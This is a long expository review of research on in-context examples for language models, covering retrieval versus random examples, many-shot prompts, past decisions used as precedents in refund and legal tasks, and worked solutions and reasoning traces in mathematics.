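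The puzzles use a hidden map. In the simplest version, sixteen fruits occupy the points of a four-by-four grid. The prompt lists fruits from a random walk in which each step goes to a neighbouring point, so consecutive fruits in the list are neighbours on the grid. It then gives six pairs of fruits, in which the second is always two steps to the right of the first. Finally, it gives another fruit, and the model has to name the one two steps to its right. A zero-shot prompt contains all of this. An example is a complete solved puzzle with the fruits in different positions, so it gives no information about the target's map.

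In open models from several families, accuracy rose with the number of examples. GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, passed 80% with 32 examples. Matsutani and colleagues had switched off its reasoning, so it had to answer at once.

Part of the improvement comes from elimination. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the final question use 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. Guessing among those three is right a third of the time without using the map, compared with about 6% for guessing among all 16. To test how much elimination explains, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the target's random walk, which destroys the map but keeps the pairs. Small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so they were mostly eliminating fruits. Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse, and accuracy above 80% is also much too high for elimination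 alone.

The examples seem to lead the models to make more use of a map they already have, rather than help them work one out. Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a Qwen3 model's hidden states which fruits were neighbours, and it did about equally well with and without examples. They then measured how much more the probability of the correct answer fell when they removed this information from the hidden states than when they removed something unrelated. The difference was larger with 16 examples than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and statistically significant in 12.

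The familiar explanation is therefore too narrow. A model may lack a fact, such as a hospital's name for a section, or it may have all the facts but lack a way to use them. A retriever is much more valuable in the first situation. In the puzzles, the example maps were random and even solved puzzles on grids of other shapes helped, so the whole gain is R − Z, the effect of having examples at all. It mattered that the examples were complete, since accuracy dropped substantially when they left out the walks or the pairs, or when their answers were random.

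This result may also depend on the ban on reasoning. A model allowed to reason at length might work out the method by itself and gain much less from the 32 solved puzzles.

### Where similar examples add nothing

The clearest evidence against retrieving similar examples comes from questions about images. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on nine kinds of task, such as counting objects and judging where they are. They chose similar examples using embeddings that combined the image and the text. Average accuracy across the models was 64.1% with no examples, 68.7% with four random ones and 68.1% with four similar ones. Similar examples beat random ones in only 11 of the 26 models.

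Even the gain from random examples came mostly from three models that had not been trained to follow instructions. One of them, the smallest version of Qwen2-VL, scored 18.4% without examples and 62.2% with four. The questions had two to four options, so 18.4% is worse than guessing, and many of its answers must have been unusable. Models that already answered in the right form gained almost nothing.

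The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The gains are in percentage points, except in the first row, which may show relative increases.

| Study | Task | Model | Similar examples vs. none | Similar examples vs. random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Sections of clinical notes (macro F1) | Seven small open models | +39.3% | +21.1% |
| Trad and Chehab | Types of flaw in code (F1) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +35.1 | +5.7 |
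| Dannenhauer and colleagues | Python with private functions (requests solved) | GPT-4 | +10.0 | +3.3 |
| Dogan and colleagues | Questions about images (accuracy) | Three models without instruction training | +35.9 | −0.5 |
| Dogan and colleagues | Questions about images (accuracy) | The other 23 models | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Dogan and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to use what is distinctive about the retrieved examples, or that the question itself mostly determines the answer. A simpler possibility is that the examples contained no useful information. A photograph of a similar kitchen does not show how many cups are in this one. Problem-solution regularity is low for such questions, so a better retriever would not help much. Regularity is higher for clinical notes, where two sections with similar wording usually belong under the same heading.

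Similar examples can also do serious harm if the case base covers the wrong subject, because a retriever returns the nearest cases even when they are far from the question. In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) gave models two examples retrieved from a collection of arithmetic word problems, even when the target was a multiple-choice science question. In one illustration, a question about the periodic table comes with a problem about painted pebbles and another about broken eggs.

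On these science questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 71.8% to 27.8%, which is close to guessing among four options. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.5% to 73.9%, while Qwen2.5-14B barely changed, from 91.1% to 90.7%. The small model's drop may not mean it became worse at science, because the arithmetic examples ended in a number while the right answer was a letter, and a limit of 256 tokens cut off many of the longer replies. Either could cause correct reasoning to be scored as wrong. An obvious precaution would be to add only examples that meet a minimum similarity.

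Gabouj and colleagues proposed a different remedy, training a model to write two new examples for each target. With examples it wrote itself, Llama-3.2-3B scored 64.5% on the science questions, far better than with the retrieved arithmetic but still worse than with no examples. The researchers suggest that such examples act as noise for small models. But the examples may just have been bad, since the small model wrote them.

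On a set of college-level science, logic and computing questions, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 50.3% to 44.4% with examples it had written itself. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 48.3% to 50.7% with examples from a 3-billion-parameter model trained to write examples for it. So a small model can write examples for a larger model without lowering the larger model's accuracy. But the gain is small, and the two sets of examples came from differently trained models, so this comparison is only weak evidence and the noise explanation remains a guess.

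### Prompts with hundreds of examples

None of these prompts contained more than 32 examples, but many current models accept a million tokens or more. An engineer with a thousand short cases could put all of them in the prompt and do without a retriever.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt and found large gains over a handful of examples on a wide range of tasks. With enough examples, the model could also overcome preferences from its training, such as reading a label in its usual sense, which a few examples often fail to do. Bertsch and colleagues compared long prompts directly with retrieval in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024). On classification tasks with many labels, accuracy kept rising up to hundreds or thousands of examples. Retrieval worked extremely well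 when the prompt was short, but its advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

In a task with 100 labels, ten random examples include the target's label about 10% of the time, 100 include it 63% of the time, and 500 include it 99.3% of the time. Retrieval helps mainly by supplying an example with the right label, so one would expect it to add less when a random selection almost always includes one. The model still has to find the relevant examples among hundreds, but its attention heads can do that.

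Another result from Bertsch and colleagues supports this view. Accuracy fell only slightly when the model processed the examples in small separate blocks, which kept most of them from influencing one another. The model therefore gained little from processing the examples together, and may have been retrieving the relevant ones as it answered. If so, retrieval still happens with a long prompt, but inside the model.

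Baek and colleagues confirmed the pattern in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2025), which covers 18 datasets and four kinds of task. With long prompts, sophisticated methods of choosing examples were not significantly better than random choice. The difficulty was now collecting enough examples, since some datasets were too small to fill the prompt.

A retriever is still necessary when the case base is too large to fit in the prompt. If a complaint and its outcome take 150 tokens, the forty thousand complaints in the earlier example come to six million. Cost is often the more practical concern, since a prompt with 1,000 complaints of that length contains 150,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 for a prompt with eight.

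Caching narrows the difference. Companies that run language models can save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later requests that begin the same way. This works for a fixed set of examples, even a very long one, but retrieved examples change with each target and have to be processed each time. According to tianpan.co's *Dynamic Few-Shot Retrieval*, an engineering blog post, caching cuts the typical wait for the first word of an answer by about 65%. The post recommends placing retrieved examples after the fixed instructions, just before the target, so that at least the instructions stay in the cache. If users send only three types of request, it recommends a fixed set of examples that covers all three.

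## Past decisions shown beside written rules

In many of the tasks above, the stored labels are the only standard of correctness. For example, a heading is correct for a paragraph of a clinical note if the hospital uses it for such paragraphs. A refund desk also has a written policy, but clerks sometimes misapply it, so some past decisions contradict it. If a prompt includes both the policy and a decision that contradicts it, the language model may follow either.

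### What a past decision can settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority a past decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if its circumstances are a good reason to think it correct. If an experienced clerk with plenty of time refused a request, a colleague who gets the same request has reason to think refusing is right. Practical authority is stronger, because the decision becomes part of the law. English and American courts must follow a binding precedent even if it was a mistake, unless they have the power to overrule it. In some other legal systems, lawyers cite earlier cases, but courts may justify a decision only by legislation and similar materials.

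When a company tells its clerks, or its language model, to decide by the written criteria, its past decisions are only evidence of what those criteria mean. They can still be useful, since a policy that excludes "minor inconveniences" rarely defines them, and past decisions show which inconveniences earlier clerks counted as minor.

Language models can follow a precedent shown beside a statute. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The statute punishes aiding and abetting, and the dispute was over whether the help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some prompts included a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and others included one that did. With the supporting precedent, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, compared with about 65%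 of the judges. It upheld the conviction significantly less often with the opposing precedent, while the judges showed no significant tendency to follow precedent. The judges were more lenient towards a defendant who had expressed regret, which made no significant difference to GPT-4o.

Newer models seem to be at least as strict. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 which state's law should apply to a car accident. In all 200 runs, it chose the law that the experiment's designers intended as the legally correct answer. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same dispute did so 52% of the time. In half of GPT-5's runs, the law governing this choice was a loose standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that such a standard dictates a single answer.

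### When a past case binds the next one

Researchers in law and artificial intelligence have worked out exactly when a past decision binds a later court. They describe each case by its *factors*. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, though other facts can outweigh it (*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, 2026). The idea comes from HYPO and its successor CATO, which, according to *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), also grouped factors under more abstract legal concerns.

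In the simplest account, called the *result model*, a past case binds a new one if the new one is at least as strong for the side that won. If side s won the past case, this means that

- every factor for s in the past case is also in the new case, and
- every factor against s in the new case was also in the past case.

In the case of the guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering, two factors favour the guest: an advertised amenity did not work properly, and the guest reported it on the first day with a video. A third factor, that the tank refills within an hour, favours the host. The near-duplicate in which the guests had left the hot tap running has the same three factors, plus a fourth that favours the host because the guests caused the problem.

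The two cases are nearly identical, except that the new guest did not cause the problem. If the company correctly refused to pay the guests who left the tap running, it can still decide the new request, which is a close call, either way. But if it mistakenly paid them, it must also pay the new guest, whose claim is stronger.

The *reason model* also takes into account why the earlier court decided as it did. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates it with an airline that would not let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on board. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, but the court ruled for the airline because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. That ruling ranks the risk above the restraint. Suppose another passenger wants to bring a restrained assistance dog that poses a similar risk. Given the earlier ranking, the court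 cannot rule for this passenger on the ground that the dog is restrained, but it can on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, which the earlier court never weighed. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* a precedent.

Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, give the reason model a precise form. A court may reach any decision consistent with how earlier courts balanced the reasons before them. They believe the model also applies when courts use precedents to interpret a statute, which is closest to a refund desk's situation. The number of factors on each side should not matter, because one factor can outweigh several and the number depends on how an analyst divides up the facts.

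The result model and the reason model don't always give an answer. For example, two precedents can require opposite outcomes in the same new case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) proposes to settle such conflicts by the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts. The reason model also requires a stated reason for each past decision, so a refund file that records only "approved" or "denied" can support at most the result model.

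### Changing the outcomes and the facts separately

Yao and colleagues tested how language models use records of past decisions. They paraphrased each of nine public policies as five or six numbered criteria. The policies included Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. They then wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without seeing past cases. They chose as targets the 65 requests that the model approved one, two or three times.

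For each target, they wrote three near-duplicates whose facts call for approval under the policy (*strong* cases) and three whose facts call for denial (*weak* cases). Three people who did not know the intended answers judged 70 of these cases from the policy alone, and their consensus matched the intended answer every time. The prompt included either the three strong cases or the three weak ones. It recorded all three as approved, recorded all three as denied, or gave no outcomes.

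For the hot-water request, the weak cases were the tap left running, a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, and a report three weeks after checkout with no evidence. In the strong cases the host cancelled the day before check-in, or the apartment had no hot water at all in winter, or no running water. DeepSeek decided the request six times under each of these conditions:

| Past cases in the prompt | Recorded outcome | Hot-water request approved |
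|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 of 6 |
| Weak | Denied | 0 of 6 |
| Weak | Approved | 6 of 6 |
| Weak | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Strong | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

The recorded outcomes of the weak cases completely reversed the decision. The facts of the cases also had a large effect, in a direction few designers would expect. DeepSeek described the hot water fault as a listed amenity not functioning when it was shown beside unlabelled weak cases, but as a minor inconvenience beside unlabelled strong ones.

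The averages over all 65 targets show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which DeepSeek approved the target, which was 51.5% without past cases.

| Recorded outcome | Strong cases | Weak cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| Not shown | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Denied | 6.4 | 32.1 |

The *label effect* is the rise in approvals when the recorded outcomes change from "denied" to "approved", averaged over the two sets of facts:

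label effect = ((40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)) / 2 = 39.1 points

The *facts contrast* is the change when strong cases replace weak ones, with no outcomes shown. It is 34.6 − 58.5, or about −24 points.

A court bound by precedent would also show a label effect. Under the result model of precedent, a company that approved three weak requests must often approve a stronger one. This could explain why DeepSeek's approval rate moved furthest from 51.5% when the records were wrong, rising to 76.7% beside weak cases marked as approved and falling to 6.4% beside strong cases marked as denied. Precedent cannot explain the other results. Correctly recorded cases would normally leave a close call open, yet they lowered approval to 40.0% and 32.1%, and unlabelled cases, which bind nobody, also changed the decisions. Regardless, the instructions told DeepSeek to apply the written criteria, so a recorded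 mistake had no authority over the target.

Which targets counted as close calls depended partly on chance, because the model had decided each one only four times. When DeepSeek decided each target 34 more times without past cases, only 24 of the 65 stayed between 25% and 75% approval. The label effect was 35.1 points on those 24 and 41.5 on the others, so it is not limited to requests on which the model is undecided.

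### Seven models

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and three of OpenAI's GPT. They also wrote a second set of near-duplicates, changing only the details relevant to the criterion that makes the target a close call. The table gives both measures in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a result the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Model | Label effect, first set | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, first set | Facts contrast, second set |
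|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (medium) | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

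The largest models did not follow the recorded outcomes, and Sol moved slightly away from them with the second set. Opus and Sol seem to have treated the criteria as the authority, as the prompt asked, much as GPT-5 did with the car accident. But an average near zero can include changes in both directions. With the second set, "approved" labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

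The facts contrast persisted in the larger models. It was negative in all twelve tests of the Claude and GPT models, and Opus and Sol had the largest contrasts with the second set. A company that switches to a stronger model may therefore remove the label effect and still make decisions that depend on which past cases the search returns.

Instructions reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning. An instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it to 29.1 points, and a statement that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the criteria reduced it to 21.8. In a test with fictional policies, turning on DeepSeek's thinking lowered the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

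### Why strong cases make a target look weak

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. One is that the model infers what the target lacks. When the past case is about a guest who had no hot water all winter, the model treats the fact that the current guest had some as decisive, even if it isn't decisive under the policy. The other is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the bar, as a good essay may seem mediocre to a teacher who has just read three excellent ones. They cite earlier work in which language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

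DeepSeek's facts contrast was almost the same whether the right answer was to approve or deny the request. On targets that the three human judges had also decided, it was −24.6 points where they approved and −25.0 where they denied. This result is consistent with both explanations.

The control with another request's near-duplicates gives some support to contrast bias, because DeepSeek's facts contrast shrank from −30.3 to −16.7 points. Contrast bias should weaken when the past cases describe another kind of problem, since comparing them with the target in detail is less informative, whereas a raised bar could affect any request. This evidence is weak, because a model can still compare the general seriousness of two different faults. The model could also have both habits.

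The label effect fell much further in the same control, from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the copying effect in older models.

### When a search picks the cases

In the tests so far, Yao and colleagues chose the past cases by hand. They then put all 780 near-duplicates into one case base and used BM25 to retrieve the three best matches under the target's policy. For 61 of the 65 targets, all three were the target's own near-duplicates. Changing the recorded outcomes of the retrieved cases from all denied to all approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 71.0 points. When the case base held no near-duplicates of the target, the same change still raised it by 25.1 points.

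Reversing every correct outcome in the past cases moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the wrong labels, or 15.6 points when near-duplicates of the target case were excluded. Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift. Unlike the cases in this test, a real case base would contain a mixture of outcomes, most of them correct.

Those two models nevertheless did worse with the retrieved cases than with no past cases, even when every recorded outcome was correct. Agreement with the human answers fell by 19.7 percentage points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol. Removing faulty records would not have prevented these drops. Sol had matched the humans in 94.9% of its decisions without any cases, so retrieval had much more room to lower its agreement than to raise it.

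Reversing the outcomes then raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points. Perhaps the obvious mistakes made the records look unreliable, so Opus relied on them less, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

These figures may not carry over directly to a working refund desk. Yao and colleagues wrote the cases themselves, and few companies have six near-duplicates on file for every new request. They also selected the targets based on DeepSeek's decisions, so another model may have found many of them easy. Humans judged only 39 targets, and the policy did not directly determine an answer for most of those. Still, the strongest models in the study did 15 to 20 points worse with correct past records, so a company should compare its own system with and without past cases before it relies on them.

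### Where past decisions did better than rules

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, found that past decisions gave large gains on tasks with no reliable written standard. For three Reddit communities, the task was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a comment. For two groups of social media users, those who had been personally targeted by toxic posts and those who had not, it was to predict how toxic the group rated a post on a scale of 1 to 5.

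For each target, an embedding search found the 15 most similar past decisions. GPT-4 Turbo read them one at a time and judged whether each was relevant. A simple program then took the most common decision among the relevant cases, using the closest case to break ties. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo decided directly from the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, from the instructions that the original raters used.

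| Group | GPT-4 Turbo: gain over rules | People: gain over rules |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, users whom toxic posts had not targeted | +23.6 | +16.7 |
| Toxicity, users whom toxic posts had targeted | +20.8 | +19.1 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 |
| r/Games | +32.9 | +16.0 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +10.6 (not significant) | +3.3 (not significant) |

The gains are in percentage points. People followed the same procedure as the model, and their gains are based on few comments, only ten for r/Coronavirus. Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole, where users describe their quarrels and ask who was in the wrong, may have gained less because its moderators are lenient in ambiguous cases.

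These results are compatible with the refund tests because the two define a correct answer differently. In the refund tests, a refund is correct if the policy grants it. Chen and Zhang counted a comment as removable if the moderators had removed it, whatever the guidelines said, so the moderators' past removals were the best available evidence. If Chen and Zhang had scored the answers by the guidelines, those removals would have been a poor guide, because the moderators often departed from the guidelines.

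How the cases were used also mattered. Participants gave a second answer, for which they could read the same 15 cases but decide as they liked. These answers were not significantly better than using the rules in four of the five groups, where the gain appeared only when the selected cases determined the result. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where free judgement beat the rules by 20.0 points. Placing past cases in a prompt and asking for a decision resembles free judgement, which Chen and Zhang could not test on GPT-4 Turbo because the cases did not fit in a single prompt. Their results are therefore evidence for a vote among cases that a model has screened, but they give little evidence about cases used as examples.

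### One precedent for each possible answer

Precedents also helped in an older study of criminal law in China, where written law is the primary authority. In *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) predicted the article of the law a court had applied, the charge and the range of the prison term. This task is usually called *legal judgment prediction*.

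A small BERT model trained on past judgments first proposed three candidate answers. For each candidate, a retriever found the most similar case with that answer among 4,000 past cases. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then compared the three precedents with the target case and chose an answer. The table shows accuracy on 1,698 cases from after the language model's training data ended.

| Prediction | BERT alone | Language model with three candidates | With candidates and precedents |
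|---|---|---|---|
| Law article | 82.6% | 54.7% | 94.2% |
| Charge | 80.5% | 83.5% | 94.2% |
| Prison term | 36.8% | 35.8% | 43.5% |

The precedents helped most with law articles, perhaps because a language model can infer little from an article's number. Given only three article numbers, the model often rejected BERT's first choice when it was correct. A precedent showed what kind of conduct the article covered. On an older collection of cases, however, the gain was smallest for law articles, at two points (from 85.0% to 87.1%), compared with ten points for charges and sixteen for prison terms.

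In one example, the defendant had rented cars from other people and sold them. BERT predicted "contract fraud", apparently because the description mentioned a contract. Given a precedent for each charge, the language model identified that the crime had not taken place during the making of the contract and correctly predicted "fraud".

Retrieving one case per answer avoids a weakness of ordinary similarity search, which may fill the prompt with cases that all ended the same way. A refund desk could do the same by always showing the closest approval and the closest denial. Showing a strong case and a weak one together might also reduce the facts contrast, but Yao and colleagues always showed three cases of the same kind when they measured it. Wu and colleagues did not test a randomly chosen precedent for each candidate answer, so how much the similarity contributed is unknown, and any fraud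 case might have explained the charge of fraud well enough.

### Arguing from many factors

Chen and Zhang left the final decision to a vote, whereas Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, used a formal argument between past cases. The argument starts from a default decision, such as rejecting a credit card application. A past case counts only if the new application has all of that case's factors. A case can defeat the default, or a case with the opposite outcome, if it has every factor the other has and at least one more.

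Suppose the bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited history and a low income but also a long, stable job. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval does not apply, because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the stable job, so the earlier rejection stands. If the new applicant also had those two factors, the approval would apply and defeat both the earlier rejection and the default.

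In the experiment, a language model read the description of each past case separately and reported whether the new application covered it and which factors they shared. A program then worked out the argument. The alternative was a single prompt containing all ten past cases and the new application, with or without instructions for the argument. Each new application had between six and ten of the ten possible factors. The figures for GPT-4o are percentages of correct decisions, averaged over the two possible defaults.

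| Method | 6 factors | 8 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no instructions for the argument | 57 | 54 | 49 |
| Single prompt with instructions | 59 | 50 | 36 |
| Separate reading, then formal argument | 35 | 70 | 97 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that language models can handle cases with few factors but need help from formal reasoning as the number grows. The table supports this conclusion less than it appears to. Random guessing would score 50%, so the single prompt never did well. The formal method's task was much easier with ten factors, because an application with all ten covers every past case, and the models tended to answer that a case was covered whether or not it was. An application with six factors covers only about one in sixteen of the possible past cases, and the program used many that should not have counted.

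The test also defined the correct decision as whatever the formal argument produces. Past cases with factors on both sides had random outcomes, so a bank's records would probably be easier for a language model to interpret than these. The models sometimes counted the factors for and against the applicant, even when told to ignore which side a factor favoured. Horty and Bench-Capon's account rules out such counting. It would also be a mistake at a refund desk, where a single exclusion in the policy can outweigh everything in the guest's favour.

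## Why worked solutions stopped helping strong models

A solved mathematics problem should be a more useful precedent than a past refund decision, because it shows how to reach the answer, while the refund decision usually records little beyond the outcome. Solved problems were more useful for a few years, but as models improved, these examples stopped raising the models' scores and in some tests lowered them.

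### Worked examples from 2022 to 2024

The language models of 2022 were bad at grade-school word problems. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models did much better when the examples in the prompt showed the steps of each solution as well as its answer. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method worked only in sufficiently large models, and someone had to write new examples for each kind of task. Kojima and colleagues soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was often enough to make a model write out its reasoning without any examples.

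Auto-CoT, which Zhang and colleagues introduced later in 2022, had a model write the worked examples. Some of its solutions were wrong, so choosing examples by similarity was risky. Suppose a model adds successive discounts of 10% and 20% and gets 30%, when the true reduction is 28%. Its solutions to the most similar stored problems probably contain the same mistake, and including several in the prompt makes the model likely to repeat it. Auto-CoT therefore grouped similar problems and took one from each group.

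Retrieving similar examples worked well when the stored solutions were reliable. Medprompt, a 2023 method from Microsoft, prompted GPT-4 with the medical exam questions most similar to the one it was answering, along with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them. GPT-4's scores rose, but retrieval was not the only cause, because Medprompt also took a vote over several runs. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that few-shot prompts lowered its scores.

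Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) replaced the case base with examples the model generates itself. In their method, *analogical prompting*, the model is prompted to recall a few relevant problems and solve them before solving the target problem. In *Relevant or Random* (2024), Chengwei Qin and colleagues prompted models to recall irrelevant problems instead and found that these could work just as well, which suggests that the benefit does not come from the analogy.

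### A mistake in the grading

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still helped newer models that were not reasoning models. It used two standard tests, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 high-school competition problems). The models came mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

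Examples seemed to help on GSM8K because of a flaw in the grading. Common evaluation programs took the last number in a reply as the answer. One reply had the correct answer, 6, in a box, but the program read 12 and marked it wrong. Models that had seen examples more often ended their replies in a form the program could read. When Cheng and colleagues took the answer from the box instead, zero-shot prompting scored higher. At first they corrected only the zero-shot scores, which biased that comparison in favor of zero-shot prompting, but in later tests they corrected all the scores.

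They also hid parts of the examples to see which parts mattered under the old grading. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", fell further when they replaced the solutions too, and returned to roughly the zero-shot level when they also removed the closing words "So the answer is". Those closing words therefore accounted for part of the apparent gain.

With the grading corrected, Cheng and colleagues put eight examples from each test's training problems in the prompt, choosing them in seven ways, including at random, by similarity, by maximal marginal relevance and by a determinantal point process. For most of the stronger models, none of the seven beat zero-shot prompting, and changing the number of examples made little difference. The best results on GSM8K were about 0.2 percentage points above zero-shot, a gain of three problems. On MATH, nearly every combination was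 worse than zero-shot.

The weaker models Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, still gained significantly from examples, as did the small Llama 3.2 1B. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 2024, did best without examples, although it is less than a quarter of the size of the two older models. The difference seems to come more from training than from size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that a few more add nothing.

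To test whether the examples were too simple, the researchers replaced the usual solutions with ones written by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, or by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The new solutions generally worked better than the usual ones. With six examples by Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH than it did zero-shot, but this was an exception.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues damaged the examples by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most combinations accuracy hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the words missing than with the examples intact. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little attention while answering. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked examples in mathematics.

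### Retrieved thinking traces that lowered accuracy

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that examples could make reasoning models perform much worse, whereas an example that a model ignores only wastes some tokens. Their case base held about 114,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, each with a thinking trace from DeepSeek-R1. For each target problem, they retrieved the cases with the most similar questions.

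The tests covered three Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters and two models, of 7 and 32 billion, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The examples matched the style of those two models' training data. The target questions came from AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Loss with one example | Loss with three examples |
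|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | about 6–16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 1–5% | 4–8% |

All five models did worse with examples on both tests, and the loss grew as Wang and colleagues added more.

The AIME losses look dramatic partly because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. If the losses are in percentage points, the models solved about two to five fewer problems with one example and up to ten fewer with three. Wang and colleagues averaged over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck on individual answers, but all the models answered the same 30 problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests would be. The losses on GPQA Diamond are smaller but are based on more questions.

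There was also no comparison with randomly chosen traces, so the negative S − Z cannot be split into its two parts. Similar traces may have misled the models, or any long trace might have done the same damage.

The length of the examples could explain much of the loss with three examples, though less of the loss with one. The traces retrieved for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, and the final solutions after them averaged another 751, so three examples took up about 20,700 tokens. The models could handle at most 32,000, which left roughly 11,000 for their own thinking, and a hard competition problem can easily need more. Random text of the same length, which Ovcharov used as a control, would have been a good test of this explanation.

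### Copying, and failing to transfer a method

To work out where the harm occurs, Wang and colleagues divide the model's work into two stages. Let x be the target, D the examples, z the model's thinking and y its answer. Then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

The first factor is the probability that the model produces the reasoning z when it has seen the examples. The second is the probability that it then gives the answer y. Examples could harm either stage. In one test, the model reasoned with an example in the prompt, but the example was removed before it wrote its answer. It did better than when the example stayed but worse than with no example, which suggests that examples harm both stages.

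Wang and colleagues then describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the model copies the steps of a similar-looking problem as if the two were the same. Their main example is an AIME problem that asks how many of the eight-digit numbers using each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The retrieved problem uses the same digits but asks for the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers. Its trace considers splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to around 18. The model reused this idea and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. According to Wang and colleagues, this ignores what divisibility by 22 requires.

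However, the copied conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 if these two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but any four of the digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18.

The copied idea leaves out the requirement that the last digit be even. Of the 4,608 numbers that pass the test for 11, half (2,304) are even. A model that stopped at the two sums would make no false step, but its unfinished argument would give double the right count.

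The idea is less useful for the problem it came from. The smallest difference in that problem is 5123 − 4876 = 247, and the digits of those two numbers add up to 11 and 25. Thinking traces contain many ideas that the model tried and dropped, and a reader can pick up one of those as easily as the method that worked. The short solutions in Cheng and colleagues' usual examples contain far fewer dropped ideas.

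In the second kind of failure, the example contains a useful method but the model does not apply it. One problem asks how many sets of chairs eight people can choose from a row of sixteen so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The retrieved solution handles a rule about neighbours by listing every forbidden pair. The same approach would work here with forbidden groups of three, starting with chairs 1–2–3 and 2–3–4. But the model skipped the list and assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which allows only 9 sets of chairs when the correct number is 2,907.

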